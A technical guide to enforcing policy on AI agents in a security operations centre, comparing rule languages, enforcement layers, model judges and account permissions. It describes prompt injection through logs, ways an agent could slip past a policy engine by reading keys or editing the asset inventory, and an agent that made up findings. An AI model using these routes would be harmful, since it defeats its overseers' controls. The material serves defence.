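| Field | Value | What the engine checks |
|---|---|---|
| Action | isolate_host | The action is in the catalogue |
| Target | Asset LT-2291 | The inventory has exactly one such record |
| Duration | 8 hours | The duration is within the limit for laptops |
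| Evidence | EDR alert 88213, SIEM event 5520174 | Both records exist, are recent and concern this laptop |
| Rollback plan | release_host, by the analyst on duty | The reverse action exists and the EDR can still reach the laptop |
| Approval | None | Only Tier 0 and Tier 1 targets need it |
| Reason | "Mass file rewriting, backups deleted" | Nothing; this is for the analyst |

The evidence field holds references to original records because an agent's summary can be wrong or invented. When Buchanan's agent couldn't complete some of its steps, it made up plausible findings, and he began requiring the raw tool output alongside every conclusion. Record numbers serve the same purpose, and a program can verify them. The engine can confirm that alert 88213 exists and concerns this laptop, but it can't confirm that the alert indicates ransomware.

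*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) uses a similar request, called a structured intent, and checks it against the system's true state before anything runs. In the paper's tests on cloud infrastructure, policy rules stopped 93% of unsafe requests, and a further check that each request was consistent with its written justification stopped the remaining 7%. A mismatch is a good reason to refuse a request, but an agent should never get extra permissions for a convincing justification, since it wrote the justification itself.

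### Five families of rules

The example sentence produced a rule about approval. Most other limits in a SOC belong to one of four more families:

| Family | Example | What the engine needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Never isolate a domain controller | The target's role |
| Approval needed | Ask before isolating a Tier 1 server | An approval record |
| Required order | Copy a computer's memory before wiping it | A record of completed actions |
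| Mandatory | Tell the system's owner within 15 minutes of isolation | A timer and proof that the message went out |
| Rate or quantity | Isolate at most five laptops an hour | A running count |

Mandatory rules are the hardest to enforce when the agent proposes an action, because an agent that forgets a required step proposes nothing for the engine to block. Teams commonly solve this by attaching the duty to a later action, for example by not letting the agent close the ticket until it has notified the owner, or by having another program perform the step automatically. If the agent drafts its whole response in advance, a program can check the plan for missing steps, as Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) do in *SOCpilot*.

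To enforce a limit on quantity, the engine should count machines rather than requests. If it counts requests and one request can name several targets, the agent can isolate 200 laptops with a single request. The count should also cover every copy of the agent, or five agents running in parallel will have five times the allowance.

### Three kinds of rule language

A team could write all these rules as ordinary program code. Specialised languages make the rules easier to read and sometimes let a computer prove facts about them, but a language that can express more is usually harder to analyse.

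AgentSpec is one of the more expressive rule languages, and each of its rules has a trigger, a check and a response. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an agent that makes bank transfers. A proposed transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a prepared action or make the model reconsider. In tests on household-robot tasks, hand-written rules prevented every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

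Each check in AgentSpec is a Python function that can query the asset inventory or go through the agent's earlier steps. It can therefore require steps to happen in a certain order as easily as it can forbid an action. But no tool can determine what every possible program will do. A team can test its AgentSpec rules on examples, but it can't expect a proof that they never allow a given action.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses narrower rules, each of which allows or forbids a named tool, with conditions on the arguments of the call. For example, a rule can let an agent send chat messages only to Alice. *Progent* restricts the conditions to comparisons, lists, text patterns and the like, so that a solver can analyse them. A solver is a program that searches for a case satisfying a set of logical conditions, or establishes that none exists.

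This lets Progent distinguish a tighter rule set from a looser one. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that rule set P allows. A proposed replacement P′ is a narrowing if

**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

meaning that P′ allows nothing that P would have blocked. Anything else is an expansion. Progent applies narrowings automatically and sends expansions for approval. In one set of tests, only 6% of updates needed approval. A SOC could use the same comparison when someone edits its rules, so that a change which lets the agent isolate one more server can't pass as a tidy-up.

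Progent's conditions cover only the arguments of the call, which is a weakness for SOC work. A request to isolate a machine contains the machine's name but not its tier. The team would have to list every critical machine in the rules, or have a trusted program add the tier to the call before Progent checks it.

Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, handles the tier more naturally. It belongs to a family of authorisation languages, which companies already use to decide which people and programs may access which data. As Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar*, a rule permits or forbids an action by a principal (whoever makes the request) on a resource (the target), and its conditions can use attributes of both. The example rule, for isolation only, could look like this:

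```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"soc-agent",
  action == Action::"IsolateHost",
  resource
) when {
  resource has tier &&
  (2 <= resource.tier || context.approved)
};
```

The agent may isolate a machine with a recorded tier if the tier is 2 or higher or a valid approval exists. The program calling Cedar sets the "approved" value after checking the approval record.

Cedar returns only allow or deny, but a SOC also needs escalate. The calling program can add this by querying Cedar twice, first with the request as it stands and then with approval included. If Cedar denies the first query but allows the second, the program escalates the request. If Cedar denies both, the program blocks it.

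Cedar's solver can compare two rule sets and produce a request that one allows and the other denies. In Cutler and colleagues' example, someone rewrites the rules of a to-do list application in which interns may not create lists. The solver finds that the new version also stops interns from viewing the lists they own, which a reviewer could easily miss.

| | AgentSpec | Progent | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
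| Conditions can use | Anything a Python function can reach | Arguments of the tool call | Attributes of the requester, target and situation |
| If no rule matches | The action runs | Block | Deny |
| If rules disagree | Every triggered response applies | Forbid wins | Forbid wins |
| A solver can show | Nothing in general | Whether a change adds permissions | Whether two rule sets differ, and where |

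For most SOC rules, a restricted language such as Cedar seems the best starting point, with separate code to enforce mandatory steps and required order. Hong and colleagues offer some support for starting with a restricted language. They examined 126 requirements for an airline and retail service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant, and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of them. Only five of those 93 needed more complex methods that track sequences of actions or flows of information. Incident response depends more on sequence than customer service does, so a SOC should expect a larger share of its rules to need those methods.

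### When no rule matches

Progent and Cedar use default deny, which means they refuse any action that no rule permits. AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule fires. *Tether*, a policy engine for agents that run arbitrary commands, uses default allow (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026).

Default allow is understandable for a coding agent, which may need thousands of commands that nobody can list beforehand, but not for a SOC agent with twenty actions in its catalogue. Default deny also makes mistakes easier to find. If the team forgets a permission, the agent fails at a legitimate task and somebody complains, whereas a team using default allow may not discover a forgotten prohibition until the agent isolates the wrong server. For containment, the engine can escalate requests that match no rule instead of blocking them, so that a gap in the rules doesn't leave an attack running.

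A policy that denies by default can still allow an action it should forbid when information is missing. Cedar skips any rule that causes an error during evaluation, as Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) note in *How We Built Cedar*. Suppose one rule permits the agent to isolate any machine with a ransomware alert, and another forbids isolating machines whose tier is 0. If a domain controller has no tier in the inventory, the second rule causes an error and Cedar skips it. The first rule still applies, so Cedar allows the isolation.

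Cedar's validator, which checks rules against a description of the data, catches this mistake if the description marks the tier as optional. It then rejects any rule that uses the tier without first checking that it exists. If the description marks the tier as required, the validator's guarantee holds only for data that includes it, so the calling program has to reject incomplete records. Putting the tier check in the permission, as in the earlier example, is safer because a missing tier then leads to a denial.

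### When two rules disagree

The permission to isolate any machine with a ransomware alert conflicts with the prohibition on Tier 0 even when the inventory is complete. Some systems settle such conflicts by applying the first matching rule, so reordering the rules can change the outcome. In Progent and Cedar, a prohibition always beats a permission. Disselkoen and colleagues proved this for a formal model of Cedar. They also proved that the model denies any request that no rule permits, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. They then ran millions of random tests to compare the model with the working software. The proofs and tests uncovered 25 bugs. This is good evidence that Cedar applies rules correctly, though it can't show that a team has written the right ones.

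With escalation added, the natural order of precedence is block, then escalate, then allow. No separate permission can override a prohibition, so any exception has to be written into the prohibition. For example, "Never isolate a server, except a backup server with two independent alerts" is a single rule.

Large organisations may also need layers, with company-wide rules above those of individual teams. Progent checks the higher layer first and uses the lower one only if no higher rule matches. Teams therefore can't override a company-wide prohibition, but they also can't tighten a company-wide permission for their own servers, so the top layer should mostly contain prohibitions.

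Precedence can't resolve a conflict between a duty and a prohibition. If one rule requires the agent to isolate any machine with confirmed ransomware within five minutes and another forbids isolating domain controllers, the engine will block the isolation of an infected domain controller and the agent will miss its deadline. Somebody has to decide beforehand which rule gives way and what the agent should do instead.

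Finding these conflicts by reading soon becomes impractical. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 200 rules make 19,900 pairs. At one minute per pair, a reviewer would need about eight working weeks, and each new rule would add another 200 pairs or more. Grouping the rules by action helps, because a rule about email rarely conflicts with one about isolating servers. If the 200 rules fall evenly into ten separate groups, only 1,900 pairs remain. But checking pairs can miss problems that arise only when three or more rules combine.

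Software can do most of the searching for overlapping conditions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent includes a tool for this, but still considers writing Progent's rules by hand error-prone. Many overlaps are intentional, since a prohibition often exists to limit a broader permission. A person has to decide whether each overlap produces the outcome the team wanted.

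### Letting a language model draft the rules

Translating a long policy into rules by hand is slow. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) tested using a language model instead, on 372 sentences about who may access what. The model had to write the rules in Rego, the language of the widely used policy engine Open Policy Agent. A single prompt produced a correct rule for 15.3% of the sentences. A pipeline that first extracted the parts of each sentence, then checked and repaired the code, reached 50.3%.

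The single prompt produced code for only 77 sentences, so most of the failures behind the 15.3% were missing rules rather than wrong ones. On those 77, it was right 74% of the time and the pipeline 91%. The wrong rules are more worrying because a missing rule is easy to notice. The model sometimes dropped a condition such as "when assigned", or turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. It also left out prohibitions. Of the eight sentences that called for one, it wrote a correct prohibition for only three, while the pipeline did so for seven. Under default deny, a missing prohibition does no harm until someone adds a broad permission that it should have limited.

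In this study, a rule counted as "correct" if it passed automatic checks, including tests built from the model's own reading of the sentence, so the tests could repeat any mistake in that reading. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's earlier *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) reported that 98.9% of its rules passed tests of requests they should refuse, but only 82.2% passed tests of requests they should allow. A rule that refuses everything would pass every refusal test, so the 98.9% figure means little by itself.

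In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) obtained better results by limiting the model's task to filling in a fixed form that records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. An ordinary program then turns the form into rules. Across 714 sentences, 95.7% of the results were faithful to the original, leaving 31 errors.

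Habib and colleagues also turned each rule back into English and asked a model whether the original sentence stated it. This check and a few simple automatic ones flagged 10.5% of the sentences for human review and caught 26 of the 31 errors. In tests of their earlier system, checks of structure alone caught only 9.2% of planted errors of meaning, such as a rule that opened a patient's whole record when the sentence allowed only an identifier. At the newer system's rates, a policy of 200 sentences would produce about nine errors, and one or two would survive the checks. That is good enough for a first draft, but a surviving error could be in the rule that protects the domain controllers.

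Models can also write rules from examples or safety guidelines. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write AgentSpec rules, which blocked 87% of risky code and prevented five of eight traffic violations. Some rules protected only the files named in the examples. Another rule, meant to prevent dangerous spills, banned a household robot from pouring anything, including water for a plant. A model writing rules for a SOC could make similar errors, such as protecting only the three domain controllers named in its examples.

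*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) is closer to the subject, since it includes a SOC application and compares its draft policies with ones written by security engineers. However, its drafts are instructions for another model to enforce, so they can't give the certainty of a coded rule. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into structured data, which a program can check against the definitions of the agent's tools without a model or a set of tests.

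Progent has a model write new rules for each task. On a set of prompt injection tests, these initial rules cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 2.5%. The method assumes that the user's request is trustworthy when the model writes the rules, but a SOC agent's task often starts with an alert, which may contain text from the attacker. A SOC should therefore draft and review its rules before an incident, and any rules that a model writes during one should only narrow what the agent may do.

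### Requirements that resist formalisation

Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements and judged that code probably couldn't enforce 33 of them (26%). These included rules about tone, bans on unsupported statements, some conversational procedures and anything that depended on common sense. The share ranged from 1 of the 18 requirements for the in-car assistant to 23 of the 57 for medical records. The medical figure is uncertain because a language model wrote those requirements, but SOC policies may well resemble them, since they also rely heavily on professional judgement.

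"Containment must be proportionate" is a typical example. Whether isolating a server is proportionate depends on how likely the attack is, what the server does, who needs it at the time and what else might stop the intruder. The break-even formula covers part of this if the team has estimated the costs. It doesn't cover harms left out of those estimates, such as cutting off a doctor who is using a laptop to treat a patient.

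One option is a proxy, a measurable rule that approximates the requirement. "Proportionate" might become "isolate at most five laptops, none above Tier 3 in importance, for no more than eight hours". A proxy will be too strict in some cases and too loose in others. This one stops the agent at five laptops when a worm is spreading through fifty, and it permits isolating the doctor's laptop. Hong and colleagues describe the same trade-off for an airline agent that may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks. Code could block the offer until the customer replies with the exact word "compensation", which is easy to check but would turn away customers who ask for their money back.

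The team can also have the engine escalate every action the requirement applies to, so that a person makes the judgement. This works when the decision can wait and the reviewer has enough information. Otherwise the team can remove the action from the catalogue, so that the agent has no authority to take it. Hong and colleagues recommend using a second model for requirements that code can't enforce. The team could use one as an extra check on proportionality, but it would only reduce the chance of a bad decision.

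The choice should follow the grade the team has already given each action. A proxy is reasonable for isolating laptops, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. A person should usually decide whether to isolate a production server. If nobody can state when wiping a server would be proportionate, the agent shouldn't have that command.

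## Choosing where the rules are enforced

A team that has written the rule "never isolate a domain controller" must also decide where to enforce it. The rule can go in the agent's prompt, in a check on the agent's whole plan, in a second model that judges each proposal, in a check on each tool call, or in the permissions of the account that runs the command. The information available for enforcing the rule, and the way enforcement can fail, are different in each place.

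| Place | Works from | Tends to miss | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Everything the agent has read | Rules the model misapplies or an attacker overrides | The action runs, often with no error |
| Plan check | All the proposed steps together | Changes after the plan is made | A bad plan goes ahead, or a good one loses a step |
| Model judge | Whatever text the team gives it | Cases that also fool other models | A wrong verdict, which may change on a second try |
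| Tool-call check | One exact request and current records | Steps the agent never proposes, and bad decisions within the rules | The action runs or stops, depending on the settings |
| Account permissions | The account, the command and sometimes the target | Approvals, timing and reasons | Excess rights stay available, or containment becomes impossible |

### Rules in the prompt

Putting a rule in the prompt takes the least work, and the prompt can include requirements that no program can check, such as proportionality. But if the model breaks a rule that is only in the prompt, the tool still runs. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested an agent that handled airline bookings with tools that accepted any well-formed command. In 78% of its failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. The agent used GPT-4o mini, now an old model, but the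 lack of error reports was due to the tools.

In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri and colleagues tested a written policy on 200 closed incidents from one financial-sector SOC, about three-quarters of them malware or suspicious activity. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, each drafted two response plans per incident, one with the policy in the prompt and one without, for a total of 800 plans. A plan could include any of five actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a host, reset administrator credentials, block an outbound address and restore a host. The models could only propose these actions, not execute them.

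| Model | Plans breaking a rule, no policy in prompt | Plans breaking a rule, policy in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same policy text made Claude much worse and GPT-5.2 slightly better. Three reruns gave almost the same overall results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The study doesn't establish the cause. The policy may have drawn Claude's attention to actions it would otherwise have left out. The format may also have contributed, because a plan could only list action names and couldn't include conditions such as "restore the host once someone approves". Some of the violations could therefore have been suggestions that a person would have approved.

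A newer model did much better with a policy in its prompt. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 with requests designed to make it break business rules, such as a limit on transfer size. The agent broke a rule in 98.5% of these tests without the policy and 14.8% with it, although with the policy it also refused 8.8% of legitimate requests. These tests differ too much from the SOC incidents for a direct comparison, but together the two sets of results suggest that a team should measure how its policy text affects its own model, and measure it again when the model changes.

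Prompts are weaker still against prompt injection. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, planted instructions in data read by two small open models. A warning in the prompt barely reduced the share of attacks that the smaller model obeyed, from 67% to 65%, and reduced the larger model's share from 86% to 55%. Marking untrusted text and adding a detector cut these shares to 12% and 0%, but the attacks didn't adapt to the defence.

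*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls prompt rules "Pretty Please" policies and advises against relying on them wherever firmer enforcement is available. The rules should still stay in the prompt when a program enforces them. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine that shows the agent its current rules, gives two reasons: the agent can plan steps that the engine will allow, and if the engine refuses a step, an explanation can help the agent recover. For example, if the prompt includes a rule against isolating the file server, the agent might go straight to disabling the stolen account.

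### Checking the whole plan

A plan check examines all the proposed steps before any of them runs, so it can find missing steps or steps in the wrong order. The checker in *SOCpilot* is an ordinary program that repairs plans. It inserts mandatory steps that the model left out, adds evidence collection before a restoration, and removes any action that lacks required approval.

The checker removed 466 unapproved actions from the 800 plans, including 431 host restorations and 35 isolations. Task coverage, the share of the analysts' own actions that a plan also contains, did not fall in any run. Barbieri and colleagues conclude that SOCs should enforce policy on the proposed actions rather than rely on the prompt.

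The conclusion is sensible, but the numbers support it less than they seem to, because only the approval rules fired. The rule requiring containment applied to one specific sign of an attack, which none of the 200 incidents contained, and no plan triggered the rule about collecting evidence first. The researchers showed separately that the checker can insert and reorder steps, but the 800 plans don't test how well it does this.

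Removal also guarantees compliance, however good or bad the plan was, because a program that deletes every unapproved action leaves none behind. The coverage result is guaranteed too, because deleting actions that the analysts never took can't reduce a plan's overlap with what they did. The models proposed 431 restorations and 35 isolations that were not in the analysts' records, and the checker removed the same number of each.

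The study counted rule violations by the analysts in 0 of 200 incidents, but it had no approval logs, so this result can't show that the models break the rules more often than analysts do. The study used a fixed mapping to translate the analysts' recorded tasks into the five actions and to infer their approvals. The mapping never produced a restoration and treated the isolations as approved, so the analysts would have scored zero even if they had skipped every approval.

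The study shows that both models often proposed actions that needed an approval nobody had recorded, and that a program can reliably find these actions when the plan is a typed list. What to do with them is a separate choice. In a live incident, escalating a proposed isolation to a person would usually be better than deleting it. When the researchers recalculated the results as if the 466 actions had been held for a person, coverage stayed the same, but analysts would have had more proposals to review.

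The models also left out a credential reset 515 times when the analysts had performed one. The checker didn't add the missing resets because no rule required them, so a plan can follow every rule and still leave the intruder with a working password.

A plan check is also weaker for an agent that acts as it investigates, because the plan may change. The agent may plan to isolate one laptop, then find the same malware on a server and revise its plan. The team would have to check the revised plan too, and would still need to make sure that the agent's commands matched it.

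### A second model as judge

A model judge reads the proposed action and decides whether it follows the policy. It can apply rules in plain language, so a team can use it before anyone has turned the policy into code. Shang and colleagues compared several judges on the same set of proposed actions:

| Judge | Tests in which a violation got through | Legitimate tests with a wrongly blocked action |
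|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained for this task | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The trained judge is a small open model that learned from thousands of examples of similar rules. It let through the fewest violations, but still about one in twelve. That may be acceptable for a limit on email recipients, but it is far too many for a rule about domain controllers. Shang and colleagues recommend such judges for policies that nobody has written as code, and say that a team with a complete coded check can use that check directly.

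A model judge can also do worse than simple rules on familiar cases. *AgentTrust* (2026), which combines the two, reports that its judge alone is no more accurate than its rules on the kinds of case the rules were built for. The judge is more useful on cases the rule writers did not foresee.

How well a judge works depends partly on what it reads. *ScopeJudge* (2026) compares five choices of input for a judge, ranging from just the policy and the proposed command to the agent's full record. The shortest input gives an attacker almost no way to get text to the judge, but it also gives the judge little evidence. The full record includes log entries and other tool output, so text that misled the agent can also mislead the judge. A SOC could start with the typed request and facts from its own inventory, and add raw logs only if tests show that they help.

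When a coded rule blocks an action, an investigator can read the rule and reproduce the decision. A model judge can write an explanation, but that explanation may not describe how the model reached its verdict, and the same request might get a different verdict next time. The judge also delays every action it reviews, because each review requires a model call.

### Checking each tool call

The policy engine described earlier usually runs between the agent and its tools. There it has the exact command and target, and it can look up the target's criticality tier just before the command runs. *NOMOS* shows how much a check at this point can add to rules in a prompt. With an airline's policy in its prompt, a 26-billion-parameter open model still broke the rules that the test measured in 66.3% of its attempts to change a record. With a coded check on each call, the rate fell to 2.6%. On a retail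 version of the test, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

The check works only if its rules are correct. A model drafting rules for *NOMOS* turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the ones that authenticate users. A SOC could make the same mistake with "confirm the alert before taking any action" if the rule also blocked the log searches needed to confirm it.

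Reddy and colleagues found large differences between hand-written rules too. Four rules raised the share of airline tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, but almost all the gain came from a single rule, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another rule was right in only 5% of the cases where it blocked a call. The rules also added little where the tool already enforced the policy, so a team should find out which commands its EDR refuses before writing rules.

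Rules also have to cover the details of a request. Aljumaily and colleagues tried 33 harmful requests against four increasingly strict checks. A list of permitted tools would have let 27 through, simple checks on the arguments 18, stricter argument checks 6, and a check that tied each permission to the user's task only 1. Some requests got past the simple checks by adding a recipient to a list or giving a file path that led outside the permitted folder. In a SOC, the command that isolates a laptop also isolates a domain controller, so a list of permitted tools is nearly useless by itself.

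A valid format isn't enough either. Addington, in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (2026), tested a GPT-4 agent on 50 synthetic incidents. The unguarded agent took a harmful or incorrect action in 22% of the incidents with injected instructions or misleading logs. Requiring a correctly typed request lowered this only to 18%. Checking the request against the SOC's rules and records lowered it to 0%, but also blocked 6% of valid responses to real threats.

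The team must also decide what happens when the check itself crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call through, which avoids new interruptions in a booking system, whereas He and Yu block the call. For containment, denying the command and immediately alerting a person is safer than running it unchecked.

### PocketAgents and its shared runtime

A SOC may end up with many agents, each for a different kind of attack. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) puts the check in a runtime that all the agents share. Each agent consists of three data files: a manifest that lists the actions it may request and the fields its report must contain, a prompt that explains how to investigate, and a context file that gives local facts such as trusted parts of the network. A team can add an agent without changing the runtime's code if the runtime already supports the actions it requests,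 so a reviewer can find the agent's limits by reading its manifest.

The agent searches the logs within a fixed number of queries and then submits a typed report. The runtime rejects the report if a required field is missing or the manifest doesn't list the action. Otherwise it carries out the action, unless the agent reported that it did not confirm an attack.

The researchers ran two agents against a simulated attack modelled on DarkSide, the ransomware used against Colonial Pipeline. One agent looked for connections to the attacker's control server and the other for stolen data leaving the network. Each ran three times with each of three models, making 18 runs.

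| Outcome | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid report, connection blocked | 13 | Attack stopped at the first computer, no files stolen |
| Malformed report, rejected | 4 | Seven computers infected, four files stolen |
| Valid report, attack not confirmed | 1 | Seven computers infected, four files stolen |

GPT-5.2 stopped the attack in all six of its runs, Claude 3.5 Haiku in five and GPT-4o mini in two. In its failed run, Haiku wrote eight reports during the investigation but left the report out of its final message. The runtime therefore did nothing, and the attack ran to completion because of a formatting error. Ignoring the earlier reports is defensible, since the agent might have revised its conclusion. These are old models, and current ones would probably produce fewer malformed reports, but a SOC should still have the runtime ask once for a corrected report and then escalate.

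The experiment shows that the runtime works and makes failures easy to classify, but not that the typed report improved containment, because the researchers ran no comparison without one. All 18 runs used the same attack scenario, and none contained only harmless activity, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the agents would block legitimate traffic. The researchers also didn't test prompt injection.

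The runtime did not check that the address to be blocked appeared in the logs the agent had read. The researchers checked this afterwards and found that every block had hit the attacker's server. An automatic check would catch invented addresses, but not every mistake. In one run, the same address received ordinary monitoring data on one port and the attacker's traffic on another. Both kinds of traffic were in the logs, so the agent had to use its own judgement to tell them apart.

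### The permissions of the account

A check on tool calls works only if every command passes through it. An agent that can read the EDR's access key from a file can contact the EDR directly and skip the policy engine. He and Yu prevent this by keeping credentials outside the agent if they can be used to change a system. After their control program approves a request, it creates a credential that covers only the requested action and expires when that action is complete.

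*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential nobody issued, however well it reasons or evades other controls. This is the main attraction of account permissions. A more capable model may find a gap in a prompt or fool a judge, but it can't use a right its account lacks unless it obtains another account.

Organisations often neglect least privilege, the practice of giving each account only the rights it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more rights than they needed. It also reports the common advice to give each agent its own identity. An agent that borrows an administrator's account inherits all of that person's rights,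 and the logs may not show whether the agent or the administrator acted.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends attaching permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting identity. The agent can still keep one identity, so that the logs are clear, and receive temporary rights for each incident. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for a broader scope than anyone intended. In a SOC, a program should therefore set the scope of these rights from the type of alert and the asset inventory, not from the agent's description of the task.

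Account permissions usually can't depend on an approval record, the change calendar or the number of machines already isolated, so an account with the right to isolate laptops can isolate every laptop in the company.

Permissions that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent may have no access to sensitive data but be able to approve someone else's access, or may influence another agent that has the rights it lacks. In a SOC, an agent might have no right to isolate critical servers but be able to edit the asset inventory. If it changes the payroll server from Tier 1 to Tier 3, the policy engine will let it isolate the server. The team should treat write access to any record the engine relies on as a right to change the rules.

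### Combining the layers

As with two attack detectors, multiplying the miss rates of stacked checks gives their combined miss rate only if their errors are independent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Rules that searched the text of each action missed 13.4% of the 560, and a model judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.4% of the 560 would get past both checks, and 1.3% did.

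Two judges did much worse. Each missed 10.5%, so independent errors would have left 1.1%, but together they missed 5.2%. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

**n = ln(P) / ln(g)**

where P is the share of harmful actions that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge added the equivalent of about a third of a layer. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2.1. The other pairs followed the same pattern, and choosing judges from different companies helped little.

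However, rules add little protection in areas they don't cover. On a separate set of cloud and software-deployment tasks, Yang's rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions. The rules matched known dangerous patterns, so an unfamiliar command could get through, whereas a default-deny engine would block it. The study also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and a determined one could search for actions that both layers miss.

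Yang's results also depend on whether escalating an action to a person counts as stopping it. One judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions when it counted and 9.8% when it didn't. A SOC can use the lower figure if its system waits for approval, but should use the higher one if the system lets the action proceed when nobody answers.

For a SOC, this favours combining different kinds of check over adding more of the same kind. The prompt should contain the rules so that the agent wastes less time on forbidden actions. A plan check is worthwhile when the agent drafts its response in advance. The policy engine should then check every command. A model judge can review the actions that the engine allows and escalate doubtful ones, but it should never overturn a block or grant a permission.

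Account permissions should be the last layer, because they still apply when the engine has a bug, uses a wrong record or never receives the request. The agent's account might have permission only to read logs. The engine's account could have permission to isolate laptops and ordinary servers but no rights over domain controllers, so a person would have to isolate those with a separate account.

Suppose injected text causes the agent to try to isolate a domain controller that the inventory wrongly lists as a laptop. The engine allows the command, but the EDR blocks it because the engine's account has no rights over that machine. This works only if the EDR doesn't take its list of machines from the same inventory. Someone should keep the list of domain controllers separately, which is easy because even a large company has few of them.

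## Rules that depend on context and on earlier actions

Whether the agent should isolate a machine depends on what the machine does and what else is happening. It can also depend on what the agent has already done, because actions that are harmless on their own can do serious damage together.

Suppose two relay servers forward a factory's logs to the SOC, and either can carry the whole load. The agent finds malware on one relay and isolates it, which is harmless because the other takes over. Twenty minutes later, it finds the same malware on the second relay and isolates that too. Both relays are in the same criticality tier, so a rule that evaluates each request separately will allow both isolations, and the SOC will stop receiving logs from the factory.

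Agent-Lock, a policy engine that Addington described in February 2026, combines rules that depend on context with rules that depend on earlier actions. It is designed for the case where an attacker is already inside the network and can get text into the logs, so the agent may only propose actions.

### The records behind a decision

Agent-Lock keeps seven sets of records. The last column gives illustrative uses.

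| Record | Contents | Possible effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Each machine's criticality tier and owner | Allow isolation of a laptop, block it for a domain controller |
| Identities | Whether an account belongs to an executive, an administrator or a program | Escalate before disabling an account that runs a service |
| Time | Business hours, change freezes, maintenance windows | Allow a restart at night but not at noon |
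| Change tickets | Who approved a change, what it covers, which actions it permits | Leave a server alone during its migration |
| Budgets | Disruptive actions allowed per machine or account in a period | Escalate the sixth isolation in an hour |
| Network dependencies | Connections that monitoring and login systems need | Block the isolation of the last working relay |
| Evidence trust | A score for each source of evidence | Refuse to act on a browser name alone |

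In one of Addington's scenarios, an agent sees a heavily loaded server, fails to connect the load with a maintenance window, and kills the backup process, causing data loss. A rule that checks for a change ticket could prevent this. But attackers can also exploit tickets. Addington considers one who alters a malicious file's timestamp so that it falls within an approved update. A ticket should therefore limit the agent's actions on the machines it lists, without leading the agent to treat all activity during the window as legitimate. If the ticket covers a database upgrade, the agent should still investigate a new administrator account.

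Agent-Lock treats any machine missing from the asset records as Tier 0. This protects a domain controller that nobody has recorded, but it also protects every unrecorded laptop, including infected ones. Escalating would be better, as it would be for a missing tier.

### Evidence an attacker can't write

Before the agent reads a log, Agent-Lock removes or neutralises text that looks like an instruction and labels each field with its source. Filters of this kind will miss some wordings, so the labels matter more. When the agent proposes a disruptive action, it must cite its evidence, and the engine checks that

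**τ(p) ≥ θ**

where p is a particular field from a particular source, τ(p) is its trust score between 0 and 1, and θ is the required level of trust. Two fields in one log can deserve very different scores, since a web server records the time of a visit itself but takes the browser name from the visitor. Agent-Lock adjusts the scores as incidents show which evidence was reliable.

In Addington's sample code, however, the engine takes the source's name from the agent's request. A hijacked agent could therefore act on the browser name while citing the EDR as the source. The engine should open the cited record and determine the source itself.

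*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) instead prevents its model from giving a verdict until it has corroborating evidence from at least two distinct sources. The model, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses each step of an investigation. It can query the EDR, the user directory, threat databases or the firewall, or it can finish with a verdict. Because the rule limits the verdict itself, it could also help when an attacker injects text to persuade an agent to close a ticket, which a check on containment commands would miss.

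Different sources may still share an origin. The SIEM collects alerts from the EDR, so finding the same alert in both adds no evidence. An attacker who can send web requests and emails can also plant matching false records in two logs. A stronger rule would require two records with separate origins, at least one from a source that outsiders can't write to. Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested the system on eight days of unseen data from a real network with staged attacks. They report that 91% of its detections were correct and that it found 87% of the attacks. They didn't test it without the two-source rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown.

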